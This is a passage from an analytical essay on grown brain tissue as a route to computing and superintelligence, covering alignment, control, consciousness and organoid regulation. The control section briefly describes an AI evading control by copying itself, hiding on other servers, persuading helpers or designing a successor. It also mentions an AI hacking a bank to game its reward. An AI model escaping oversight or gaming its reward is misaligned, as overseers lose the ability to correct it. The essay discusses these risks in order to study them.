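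Tissue doesn't have to beat digital AI to be useful. Hon Weng Chong, who runs Cortical Labs, says biological computing "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse", and suggests using it for drug discovery, humanoid robots, cybersecurity and fraud detection. Ángel Goñi-Moreno, who works with modified living cells in Spain, is similarly looking for tasks on which they outperform silicon, according to Scientific American.

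Drug discovery is the strongest case for using grown tissue, and companies already use these systems for it. Researchers can give a culture an experimental drug and see how its learning changes. The cells are valuable because they are human neurons, whether or not they compute efficiently, so success in this market would be little evidence that tissue can compete with AI.

The other suggestions are harder to defend. A robot can't wait 6 to 12 seconds for each move, although better codes might shorten the delay. A bank could use neurons to detect fraud, but it would have to train and test a new culture every six months, and each one would behave a little differently. Digital programs already detect fraud, and the bank can inspect them, copy them and keep them for years.

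Engineers might instead use what researchers learn from tissue in silicon chips. Hartung thinks biocomputing could help them design neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of neurons. Liu and colleagues say that existing ones, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, use only milliwatts, but that versions approaching the complexity of the cortex would need kilowatts or megawatts. A brain uses far less. But a company could copy a chip's contents exactly and switch the chip off overnight.

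## Whether a grown mind would share human values

A grown superintelligence would probably arrive later than a digital one, if it arrived at all, but some people think it would be safer. They worry that it will be hard to give a powerful digital AI goals that people would still endorse once it is too capable to correct, which is known as the alignment problem. A mind made of human brain tissue might already care about the things humans care about.

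### The argument for safety

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case most directly. It claims that a biological superintelligence would solve both the alignment problem and the problem of controlling a more intelligent system "by avoiding them entirely". Someone would have to build it before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. The post doesn't spell out its reasoning, but the argument seems to need three premises:

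1. A mind whose brain works like a human brain will have human-like motives.
2. A mind with human-like motives will use superhuman intelligence safely.
3. A biological superintelligence will have a brain that works like a human brain.

If all three are true, a biological superintelligence will be safe without any further work on alignment.

The third premise is true by the post's own definition. The post counts any superhuman mind as biological if its functional architecture closely resembles a human brain's, whatever it is made of. Its examples are brain emulations, brain implants, coarser simulations of brains, and people with bioengineered brains, while organoids come up only in a reader's comment.

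The third premise needs evidence in the case of grown tissue. A free-standing brain would consist of human cells, but those cells might not work together as they do in a person. A good emulation on computer chips would have a human brain's organisation without its cells. Since the argument depends on organisation, it supports such an emulation better than it supports grown human cortex.

The transplant experiments also suggest that transplanting human neurons doesn't transfer human motives. The rats with human grafts still behaved like rats, and the mice whose cortex was mostly human still behaved like mice, as far as anyone could tell. The grafts were small and immature, so this is weak evidence about a large adult brain, but it fits a theory about where motives come from.

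### Where drives come from

The theory comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two interacting systems, one for learning and one for steering.

The learning system, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts life with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Genes largely determine its circuits, and its reward signals train the learning system. On this account, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to win friends mainly because their steering systems reward different things. Compassion and curiosity originate in the steering system, although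 experience affects how people act on them.

Chen and Macosko (2026) say in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that recent maps of the cells in the mouse brain fit this division. The cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat the same cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised ones. They think this is because one general learning method can serve many purposes, whereas every innate drive or reflex needs its own circuit. They also cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel sudden despair, shame or extreme generosity.

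This evidence is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. Many of the specialised cells may run the body, since even swallowing requires precise control of dozens of muscles. Stimulating one region can also trigger a feeling that depends mostly on other regions.

Swapping tissue between species is a better test. *Brain switching* (Balaban, 2005) reviews experiments in which researchers replaced parts of chicken embryos' brains with the same parts from quail. Newly hatched chicks and quail that have never heard an adult bird mostly prefer to approach their own species' maternal call. Every chick given quail tissue from one region around the upper midbrain approached the calls as a quail would. The chicks' own voices did not explain the change. In other experiments, quail midbrain tissue altered the rhythm of the chickens' crowing, but forebrain tissue did not.

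Balaban also describes informal reports from the 1970s, in which Paul Pietsch put the brains of algae-eating frog tadpoles into meat-eating salamander larvae. Only four of the twelve animals recovered enough to swim. These four inspected worms but never ate them, while salamanders that received another salamander's brain went back to eating normally. However, the four ate nothing at all, so their new brains may have worked badly. Salamanders that received only a tadpole's cerebral hemispheres kept their normal appetite for meat. This result is more informative, because it suggests that the upper part of the brain did not determine what the animals wanted to eat.

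The chick experiments show that an inborn social preference can depend on a small region outside the cortex, although running to a mother's call is much simpler than caring about strangers. The cortex also matters for human values, since damage to its front part can leave people impulsive or indifferent to others. If human values need both the cortex and regions outside it, growing human cortex alone would not be enough to produce them.

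### What a mass of cortex would want

Most proposals for a grown brain concentrate on cortex. If Byrnes is right, a large mass of cortex could learn but would have few or no drives of its own. A mind that wants nothing has no reason to seize power, but its builder would have to supply rewards to get it to do useful work.

Cortical Labs already does this in a simple way with the pulses it gives cultures after a success or a failure. The electronics then do the job of the steering system, and the builder has to decide what to reward, which is the alignment problem again. Byrnes gives the example of an AI rewarded whenever a bank balance goes up, which works well until the AI is clever enough to hack the bank. A cortex with the same reward could fail in the same way, even if every neuron in it were human.

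A builder could also try to grow the missing structures. Laboratories can already make organoids that resemble the hypothalamus or the midbrain. But Chen and Macosko's account suggests that this would be harder than growing cortex. They argue that evolution enlarged the human cortex mainly by making more copies of the same units, while the steering regions contain hundreds of small, specialized circuits. A builder could therefore add learning capacity by growing more of the same tissue, but would have to get many different circuits right to produce human motives. Builders might be able to grow a capable mind, like Stapledon's unfeeling brains, well before they could grow a kind one.

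The steering circuits would also lack most of their usual input. A hypothalamus responds to hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones, but a brain in a tank would have no body to produce these signals. Social drives need faces, voices and touch. Some children who spent their early years in severely neglectful Romanian orphanages had social difficulties that lasted into adulthood, even after loving families adopted them. These children had human brains and bodies and at least some human company. A brain in a tank would have no body and far less company unless its builder gave it a real or simulated body and people who spent years raising it.

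A good upbringing would not make up for missing drives, however. Chimpanzees raised in human families did not grow up with human values. A grown mind would probably need both the right drives and the right experience to share human values, and nobody knows how far either could differ from the human norm before the mind's values did too.

### Value drift

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen warns that brain emulation could produce a human-like mind with distorted or alien values, which he calls value drift. He gives two main reasons. The structures below the cortex matter especially for values, but their more varied biology makes them harder to model accurately. Researchers would also fill gaps in their knowledge by trying things and keeping whatever worked, which would shape the mind differently from a normal human childhood.

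He considers value drift much more likely with emulation than with the other methods on his list, because emulation must create a working mind from nothing, while the others start with a normal human brain and change it. His list includes grafts and vat links but not a free-standing grown brain, which would also have to start from nothing.

His first reason applies less strongly to grown tissue. Someone who emulates a hypothalamus has to understand it well enough to write a program, whereas stem cells carry human DNA and might build much of it themselves. They might also fail to, because brain tissue grown outside a body, as in organoids, develops incompletely.

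His second reason applies at least as strongly. A builder would keep the signals, drugs and training methods that improved the tissue's performance, which would favour humane values only if the builder could also measure them. Grown tissue would also start without the memories and character that an accurate emulation would copy from a person.

### A person who gains tissue

Grafts and vat links avoid much of this problem because the person keeps their drives, memories and relationships. Friends could notice if their character changed. If the new tissue had a switch, doctors could turn it off and see whether the old character returned.

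This protection might weaken as the new tissue took over more of the person's thinking. The brain's reward signals depend partly on dopamine, which midbrain cells release across wide areas. Dopamine fibres might grow into a graft, but they couldn't reach tissue in a vat, so electronics would have to imitate their signals. If the imitation was poor, the vat tissue might learn to pursue things the person's own brain would not have rewarded.

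A reader of *Biological superintelligence* had a similar worry about brain implants, and compared them to the AI in the film *Spider-Man 2* that runs Doctor Octopus's mechanical arms and takes control of him. Nothing like this has happened with a graft, but small changes to reward signals can affect what people want. For example, some Parkinson's drugs imitate dopamine, and a minority of patients who take them start gambling compulsively.

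A mind that kept entirely human motives could still be dangerous. Those motives include ambition, jealousy and revenge, and people with great power have often used it badly. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai points out that machine-learning systems tend to go wrong in situations unlike those they trained on, and expects human values to have the same weakness. Chen and Macosko give biological examples. Caribou still migrate according to day length, although climate change has changed when the plants they eat grow. People still crave rich food even though it is now cheap and plentiful.

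A person far more intelligent than anyone before them would constantly face unfamiliar situations. So the second premise of the safety argument is doubtful even for an enhanced human, although a decent adult is a much better starting point than a mass of tissue with no history.

### Keeping control of a grown mind

A grown mind with bad motives might still be easier to contain than a digital one. *Restricting brain organoid research to slow down AGI* argues for tighter rules on organoids, but a commenter replies that they seem much less dangerous than digital AI, which might copy itself, hide on other servers, add computing power and think much faster than people. The commenter doubts that organoids could do any of this. A large grown brain couldn't leave its tank, and it would stop working within seconds if someone turned off its pump.

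These limits apply to the tissue, but a brain with an internet connection could still write software, persuade people to help it or design a digital successor. The post's author replied to the commenter that researchers would probably combine organoids with digital AI, in which case the digital part could still spread.

The off switch also helps only if its owner is willing to use it. Developers can restart a paused program, but stopping the pump would destroy a mind that took twenty years to grow, and might amount to killing someone. An owner with only a vague suspicion would be tempted to wait. Sedation would be a better first step because it is reversible, and anaesthetics presumably work on grown neurons much as they do on a patient's.

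It would be hard to find out what the mind wanted, because electrodes record so few of the neurons around them. Developers of digital AI don't fully understand their systems either, but they can read every number inside them and test thousands of identical copies in different situations. A grown brain would remember each test, and its developers would have no identical copy to compare it with.

*Brain farming*, a post that opposes selling computers made of living neurons, considers the claims that they would be easier to shut down and might have values closer to human ones. It argues that AI is advancing too fast for these advantages to matter much. It also reports that Cortical Labs envisions uses in AI systems, robotics and military technology, and that its chief executive wants the company to be "like Nvidia", supplying a technology for others to build on. In that case, the tissue's values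 might matter less than those of the customers who choose its rewards.

The owner of a grown mind would control its blood supply, its senses and perhaps its feelings of pleasure and distress. If the mind had human motives, it would probably resent captivity and want to escape. The owner could try to remove that wish, but doing so would change the human motives that were supposed to make the mind safe.

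A person whose brain was linked to tissue in a vat would have a milder version of the same problem, because whoever maintained the vat could threaten to disconnect part of that person's mind.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Even if a free-standing brain is a poor answer to the alignment problem, enhanced people might help solve it for digital AI. Benson-Tilsen argues for and against this idea in two essays on human intelligence amplification (HIA). Both essays assume that AGI would kill everyone unless someone solved alignment first. He mostly has genetic methods in mind, but many of his points also apply to people with added brain tissue.

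*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) uses what philosophers call a reversal test. Making people less intelligent would probably not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger.

He also argues that a good outcome takes more understanding than a bad one, just as surgery takes more knowledge than simply cutting someone. With AGI, people may get only one attempt, so they would have to find the right ideas by thinking rather than trial and error. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger sooner, and would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously more able than themselves. If millions of enhanced people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI.

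*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects reasons to expect the opposite. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them as stated, but says some seriously concern him. The most serious is that extra intelligence would speed up some activities more than others. Theoretical work on how to build AGI would speed up a great deal because it depends heavily on difficult ideas, and it is hard to regulate because it needs little equipment. Regulation would speed up less because it depends more on persuasion, negotiation and time.

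Alignment research would benefit, but perhaps less than research on making AI more capable. Someone trying to improve an AI can run many experiments and quickly see which work. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems mostly appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and that solving them takes patience and humility as well as intelligence.

He also worries that HIA would make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control would be dangerous. People who choose a risky enhancement may also be unusually reckless or overconfident.

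One commenter on part 2 suggested that intelligence must add little to strategic judgement, since several million people have very high IQs and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost nobody of any ability works on that problem. A better test would be whether the proportion of people working on it rises with intelligence, and whether it rises faster than the proportion building more capable AI.

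The case against increasing intelligence seems somewhat stronger than the reversal test implies. Laws and customs have adapted to people of roughly present ability, so a rapid increase could weaken them even if a slow one would help. According to Part 1, if society currently directs clever people into dangerous research, more cleverness may help to fix that too. But this assumes that enough of the new talent would go into fixing the problem instead of adding to it.

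Benson-Tilsen still favours HIA. In *New cause area* (2026), he says it will probably be quite helpful, though he isn't sure. He guesses that having strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 might lower the risk of catastrophe by about a percentage point, even if AGI will probably arrive within 15 years. Much of that benefit depends on governments delaying AGI.

Grown tissue would probably do worse than genetic enhancement on one of his main conditions, wide access. Part 1 says enhancement helps society restrain dangerous people if it is widely available, and part 2 assumes general access throughout. A graft or vat link would begin as expensive brain surgery for a few people. That would make a small, powerful group more likely, and part 2 warns that the members of such a group might share the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust their judgement.

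One advantage of added tissue over genetic enhancement is that the recipient is an adult with a known character. Surgeons could start with people who have a long record of good judgement. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting enhancement to good people is largely unworkable and morally fraught, but only a handful of operations would be possible at first, so someone would have to choose the patients anyway.

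## Consciousness, moral status and research rules

Anyone building a superintelligence from grown tissue would have to train the tissue for years, correct its mistakes and discard the versions that failed. Few people object when engineers do this to software, but if the tissue can suffer, any of these steps might harm it, and the builder might have no right to own it.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) warns that sentience may not increase with intelligence or brain size, so tissue might be intelligent without feeling anything, or feel pain without being intelligent. In grown tissue, though, sentience and intelligence would probably tend to increase together, because useful thought would probably require long-range connections,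 a real or simulated body and a source of rewards, and each of these matters for consciousness according to at least one serious theory.

### Why most researchers think today's organoids feel nothing

The main argument against organoid consciousness is based on what organoids lack. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) lists the missing features as mature connections between thalamus and cortex, sense organs, muscles, and a body to keep in balance. Assembloids of thalamus and cortex only partly supply the missing connections. According to global workspace theory, a brain is conscious of something when distant areas of cortex share it through long-range connections. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* concludes that current organoids don't meet this condition.

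Small size is a weaker argument against organoids being sentient. The largest organoids have one or two million neurons, about as many as a bee, and Birch thinks there is a realistic possibility that bees are sentient.

Birch puts more weight on the brainstem. For many years, neuroscientists have kept samples of cortex alive in dishes, and no one has suspected that the samples felt anything. Doctors also declare people dead when the brainstem has irreversibly stopped working, however much cortex survives. Even researchers who think consciousness occurs in the cortex generally accept that the brainstem has to switch it on. An isolated cortical organoid has no brainstem, and Birch knew of no such organoid that slept and woke.

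Madeline Lancaster, who developed the first brain organoids, also doubts that today's organoids are conscious. In an article reposted by Bioterra (2026), she says scientists should reconsider if organoids became perhaps 1,000 times larger, took on the proper shape and structure, and had some kind of body. An organoid 1,000 times larger than today's biggest would have one or two billion neurons, roughly a tenth of the number in a human cortex, so a project aiming for human scale would pass her suggested size long before reaching its goal.

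### Theories that already allow it

*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* notes that, on several theories, existing organoids could already be conscious. Integrated information theory is the best-known theory that might imply this. It equates a system's amount of consciousness with how much its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. On this theory, almost any network with feedback loops is slightly conscious, so an active organoid might be too.

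But the same reasoning would imply that very simple electronic circuits are conscious to some degree, so someone who accepts the theory still needs a reason to protect organoids and not circuits. Organoids' experience might also be neutral, like seeing a patch of grey without liking or disliking it. If welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, a being with purely neutral ones has no welfare to protect.

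These theories are a reason to keep looking for evidence, but they only weakly support restricting present research. They matter more for a large brain because, according to integrated information theory, a bigger and better-connected network could be far more conscious.

### Brain waves and other evidence

The most discussed evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Alysson Muotri's group. The researchers let cortical organoids develop for ten months and recorded their electrical activity weekly. The organoids settled into long quiet periods broken by short bursts in which much of the network fired together. As the organoids aged, the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* reports that this activity continued for months before the team shut the experiment down.

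Premature babies' brains show a similar pattern. The researchers trained a statistical model to estimate a baby's age from its EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, then applied it to the organoids. For organoids older than 25 weeks, the model's estimates were better than chance and moderately correlated with their real ages.

Birch calls this result a wake-up call but also explains its limits. The model used whatever similarities it could find and did not measure how alike the two kinds of recording were overall. Bursts separated by silence also occur in people under deep anaesthesia, who report no experience. So the experiment is good evidence that organoids follow part of the brain's normal electrical development, but weak evidence that they feel anything.

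Other experiments have given organoids some of the parts of a sensing, acting body:

- Some organoids have grown cells that respond to light, as *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes.
- Birch describes organoids that connected to a piece of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract.
- Hamilton (2025) reports that Sergiu Pașca's laboratory has recreated a human pain pathway.

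However, a damage signal alone is not pain. When people touch a hot stove, a reflex starts to pull the hand away before they feel anything.

Learning is also poor evidence of feeling. In an interview with Undark (2025), Matthew Owen compares how the Pong-playing neurons learned to how a grapevine learns to grow up a trellis.

Tests designed for animals are hard to apply to brain organoids. Birch's team uses eight criteria for pain, including whether an injured animal will learn to give itself a painkiller. Isolated tissue can't do this because it has no behaviour. In 2018, Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini suggested adapting a test for unresponsive patients, in which doctors stimulate the brain and measure how complex its response is. But researchers calibrated that test on people whose consciousness they could check in other ways, and nobody has an organoid known to be conscious for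 comparison. Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist in Bochum, is more hopeful that researchers can test organoids for a mind (Weiler, 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*).

### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch doesn't think society should wait for scientists to agree on a theory. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people design precautions. He thinks citizens' panels or similar bodies should then decide which precautions are proportionate.

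Birch proposes a brainstem rule for organoids. An organoid becomes a candidate for sentience if it grows or connects to a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Connecting to an electronic device that did the same job would also qualify it. Some scientists think the midbrain alone is enough for sentience, and Birch considers their view realistic enough to act on. Neither meeting nor failing the rule would prove whether an organoid was sentient.

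Some ethicists prefer to compare organoids with foetuses. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu argued that research needs no extra rules until an organoid resembles a foetal brain at 20 weeks. Birch replies that nobody knows when foetuses become sentient, and some estimates put the earliest possible point at about 12 weeks. The comparison also works badly for isolated cortex, which can have second-trimester cells without the rest of a second-trimester brain.

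Once an organoid is a candidate, Birch would consider banning that type of organoid, temporarily or indefinitely, or licensing research on it the way countries license animal experiments. He opposes a general ban, partly because organoids can replace some animal experiments. His approach seems sensible for small organoids, since it doesn't restrict most medical research. It would restrict a superintelligence project much more.

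### A human-sized, trained brain

The table applies these views to larger systems. The entries for large brains are inferences, since nobody has built one.

| View | Cortical organoid today | Human-sized trained cortex, no midbrain | The same, with a midbrain and a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midbrain-centred theories | not conscious | not conscious | probably conscious |
| Global workspace theory | not conscious | possibly, if something keeps it active | probably conscious |
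| Integrated information theory | perhaps slightly | probably conscious | probably conscious |
| Birch's brainstem rule | not a candidate | the rule doesn't settle it | candidate |

The views largely agree about a brain with a midbrain and a body, and disagree most about a large cortex without a midbrain. A builder might therefore leave the midbrain out to avoid the moral problem. But that would also leave out many of the circuits behind human drives, which are much of the reason to hope that the mind would share human values.

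Electronics could bring the problem back. Birch's artificial brainstem would register the system's needs, rank them by urgency, coordinate responses and regulate arousal. The pulses that Cortical Labs uses as feedback do none of this. But a life-support system would do much of a brainstem's work if it gave a large brain readings of its own oxygen and sugar levels, the brain learned to keep them steady, and a controller woke the brain and put it to sleep.

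Modular designs also make it hard to tell how many conscious beings a system might contain. On integrated information theory, ordinary digital electronics probably do little to unite the units they connect, so a brain made of 250 units joined through a switching system might be 250 conscious beings, even if it behaved as one. On global workspace theory, the same system could be a single mind if the units shared information widely enough.

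*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* explains that some philosophers base moral status on conscious experience and others on abilities such as reasoning, and that having human neurons isn't enough to confer it. A superintelligence, whether grown or digital, would by definition be able to reason, so on the second view it would have moral status even if it felt nothing. The case for feelings is stronger for grown tissue, though, because it is made of the same kinds of cell as the only brains known for certain to have them.

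### Pain, confinement and ending a life

A mind with no means of expression could suffer without anyone noticing. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who became unresponsive for about five months at 26 after her brain and spinal cord became inflamed. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious and didn't explain what they were doing. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she described being frightened and in pain, and trying to hold her breath to escape it. Distress in grown brain tissue could be even harder to detect, because Bainbridge at least had a face, a body and doctors who knew what human distress looks like.

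Training itself could cause suffering. A much larger brain might find unpredictable pulses like those used to train the Pong cultures unpleasant. A builder could try to use only pleasant feedback, but would first need to know which signals felt pleasant. If the mind could speak, it could tell the builder, but its answers would be less trustworthy if the builder had rewarded it for saying it was content.

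Confinement might not trouble a mind without human drives, but a mind with them would probably want company, variety and some control over its life. Its owner would have commercial reasons to limit all three.

Failed attempts are the most serious problem. Developers of digital AI get good results by making many versions and keeping the best. A builder who did this with human-sized brains would produce many that were damaged, perhaps with seizures or constant distress, much like Stapledon's first super-brain. Ending such a life might be kinder than prolonging it, but it would be very hard to defend creating dozens of these brains knowing that most would be damaged.

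If a healthy brain had a person's moral status, its owner couldn't switch it off when a better model arrived. Electricity would be cheap, but somebody would have to pay staff to care for the brain for decades. Freezing it instead would help only if its memories survived.

These objections are weaker for a small biological computer. Most countries allow experiments on mice, which are certainly sentient, if the expected benefits justify the harm. British research law doesn't protect bees, so a culture with the sentience of a bee might face few restrictions.

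### Animals and people with grafts

A grafted animal is already sentient, so the moral issue is how the new tissue changes its life. In *When sentience becomes a moving target*, Lavazza (2026) considers the mice in which researchers replaced missing cortex with human tissue. He suggests that such an animal might suffer more, suffer as much but lose its usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that people can't interpret.

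The mice pulled away from heat and touch as normal mice do, but this reflex can remain even if pain feels different. They also spent less time in the centre of a dark chamber than either comparison group, which researchers usually read as a possible sign of anxiety. These signs are too weak to show that the mice were distressed, but they support Lavazza's advice to keep reassessing the animals as the graft matures and to let committees stop an experiment if ordinary signs of distress become unreliable. He would also count the harm done in producing the animals, which here included killing most littermates that had a normal cortex.

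An adult who receives a graft can consent to it and describe its effects, which gives grafts a large moral advantage over a free-standing brain. The ethics of a vat link are less clear, because a large enough mass of tissue might have experiences the person doesn't share, and disconnecting it could then harm a second being.

### What donors agree to

Many organoids are grown from the cells of donors who gave broad consent, which allows future studies not yet planned when they donated. Asking permission for every new use could make research unworkable. But someone who gave blood for autism research might object to its use to grow a brain organoid, and even more to putting that organoid in an animal or a commercial computer. Participants at Asilomar discussed all these uses but did not agree on a form of consent. Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids* also asks whether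 researchers should tell donors when new techniques make more complex uses possible.

Resetting a blood or skin cell to a stem cell doesn't transfer anything stored in the donor's synapses, so the worry some donors have that an organoid might keep their memories isn't plausible. A human-sized brain grown from those cells would still be genetically close to an identical twin of the donor. If the donor changed their mind after that brain had become conscious, they couldn't simply ask the laboratory to destroy it.

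### The rules in 2026

Most existing rules protect the person who gave the cells or the animal that receives the tissue, but not a brain in a tank. In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025), Stanford bioethicist Henry Greely explains that American institutions have separate committees for human subjects and for animals, but neural organoids are neither.

The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) are the main international standard. Many funders and journals expect researchers to follow them, though they are not law. The 2021 version divides research into work that scientists need only report, work that needs specialist review, and work they should not do. Organoids in a dish need only reporting, however complex they are. Insoo Hyun, who worked on those guidelines, says in WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers,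 but their use also creates unease* that the group had a "wait and see attitude" because it didn't know how soon organoids would become a concern.

The 2025 revision dealt with embryo models, which are grown from stem cells and imitate an early embryo. In *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, Lewis and Holm (2026) welcome the clearer rules but say the boundary between these models and other three-dimensional tissue is still ambiguous.

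National embryo laws mainly affect researchers who start with an embryo. Britain doesn't allow researchers to grow a human embryo for more than 14 days, so Stapledon's method of growing a brain from a fertilised egg would be illegal there. An organoid made from reset skin cells is not an embryo. According to *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, most countries don't treat embryo models as embryos either, although Australia counts some of them and a Dutch advisory body has proposed doing the same.

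Research on chimeras, animals that contain human cells, generally falls under the rules for animal experiments. British scientists need a licence for any procedure that might hurt a protected animal at least as much as an injection does. American animal-care committees review pain and distress, but the Asilomar Conference report notes that they assume an animal's basic capacities will stay the same, though a brain graft might change them.

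Some countries have begun to respond. China issued ethical guidelines for human organoid research in April 2025 (Zhou, Lei and Han, 2025, *Charting bioethical frontiers*). In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (May 2026) recommended that the government explore future legislation for emerging biotechnologies. In October, the Council announced an alliance of regulators, funders and researchers to write guidance on consent, animal welfare and the meaning of sentience.

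Researchers themselves called for international oversight. Greely and 16 colleagues met in 2024 to draft recommendations, but The Scientist reports that they doubted they had the knowledge or legitimacy to do it. Their paper, *The need for a global effort* (Pașca and colleagues, 2025), instead asked for a continuing international process to follow the field and offer guidance. A few days later, about 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California, where scientists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

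The meeting produced principles rather than rules, and most participants preferred guidance to binding regulation. Participants wanted an organisation that would monitor the field, advise local committees and respond quickly, with little bureaucracy, but they did not decide who would run it. They suggested defining combinations of size, complexity and function that would trigger a mandatory review. The conference report proposes spending two to three years drafting guidelines and designing the organisation.

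In late 2026 a builder would face few legal limits on the size of a free-standing brain, but could hardly count on that lasting for the twenty years the brain would take to mature. Birch argues that rules for AI should anticipate where the technology might credibly go next. The same principle would suit grown brains, because a rule written after one became conscious would come too late to prevent the harm.

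### The dispute over inflated claims

Many organoid researchers worry that talk of intelligent or sentient tissue will damage medical work. The conference report warns that exaggerated claims give patients false hope and frighten other people, who may then press governments to cut funding or ban research. Patient advocates at the meeting wanted careful oversight that would not slow research. Some participants also suspected that biocomputing was being developed without a clear use.

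Biocomputing groups reply that their systems could save energy and help model neurological disease. They also point out that they defined their terms and never set out to recreate human consciousness. Kagan and others have argued that organoids are not a radical departure from older cell cultures. If that is true, the case for special rules is weaker.

The medical researchers are right that words such as "sentient" mislead patients and politicians. But careless headlines don't make the experiments worthless, and a ban on biocomputing would also stop useful drug tests. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint that ethicists spend too much time speculating about organoids joined to AI and too little on immediate problems, such as how AI analyses of organoid data might affect patients' treatment.

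Exaggeration also creates a problem for the companies, because persuading customers that the tissue is becoming intelligent makes it harder to convince regulators that nobody needs to check whether it can suffer.
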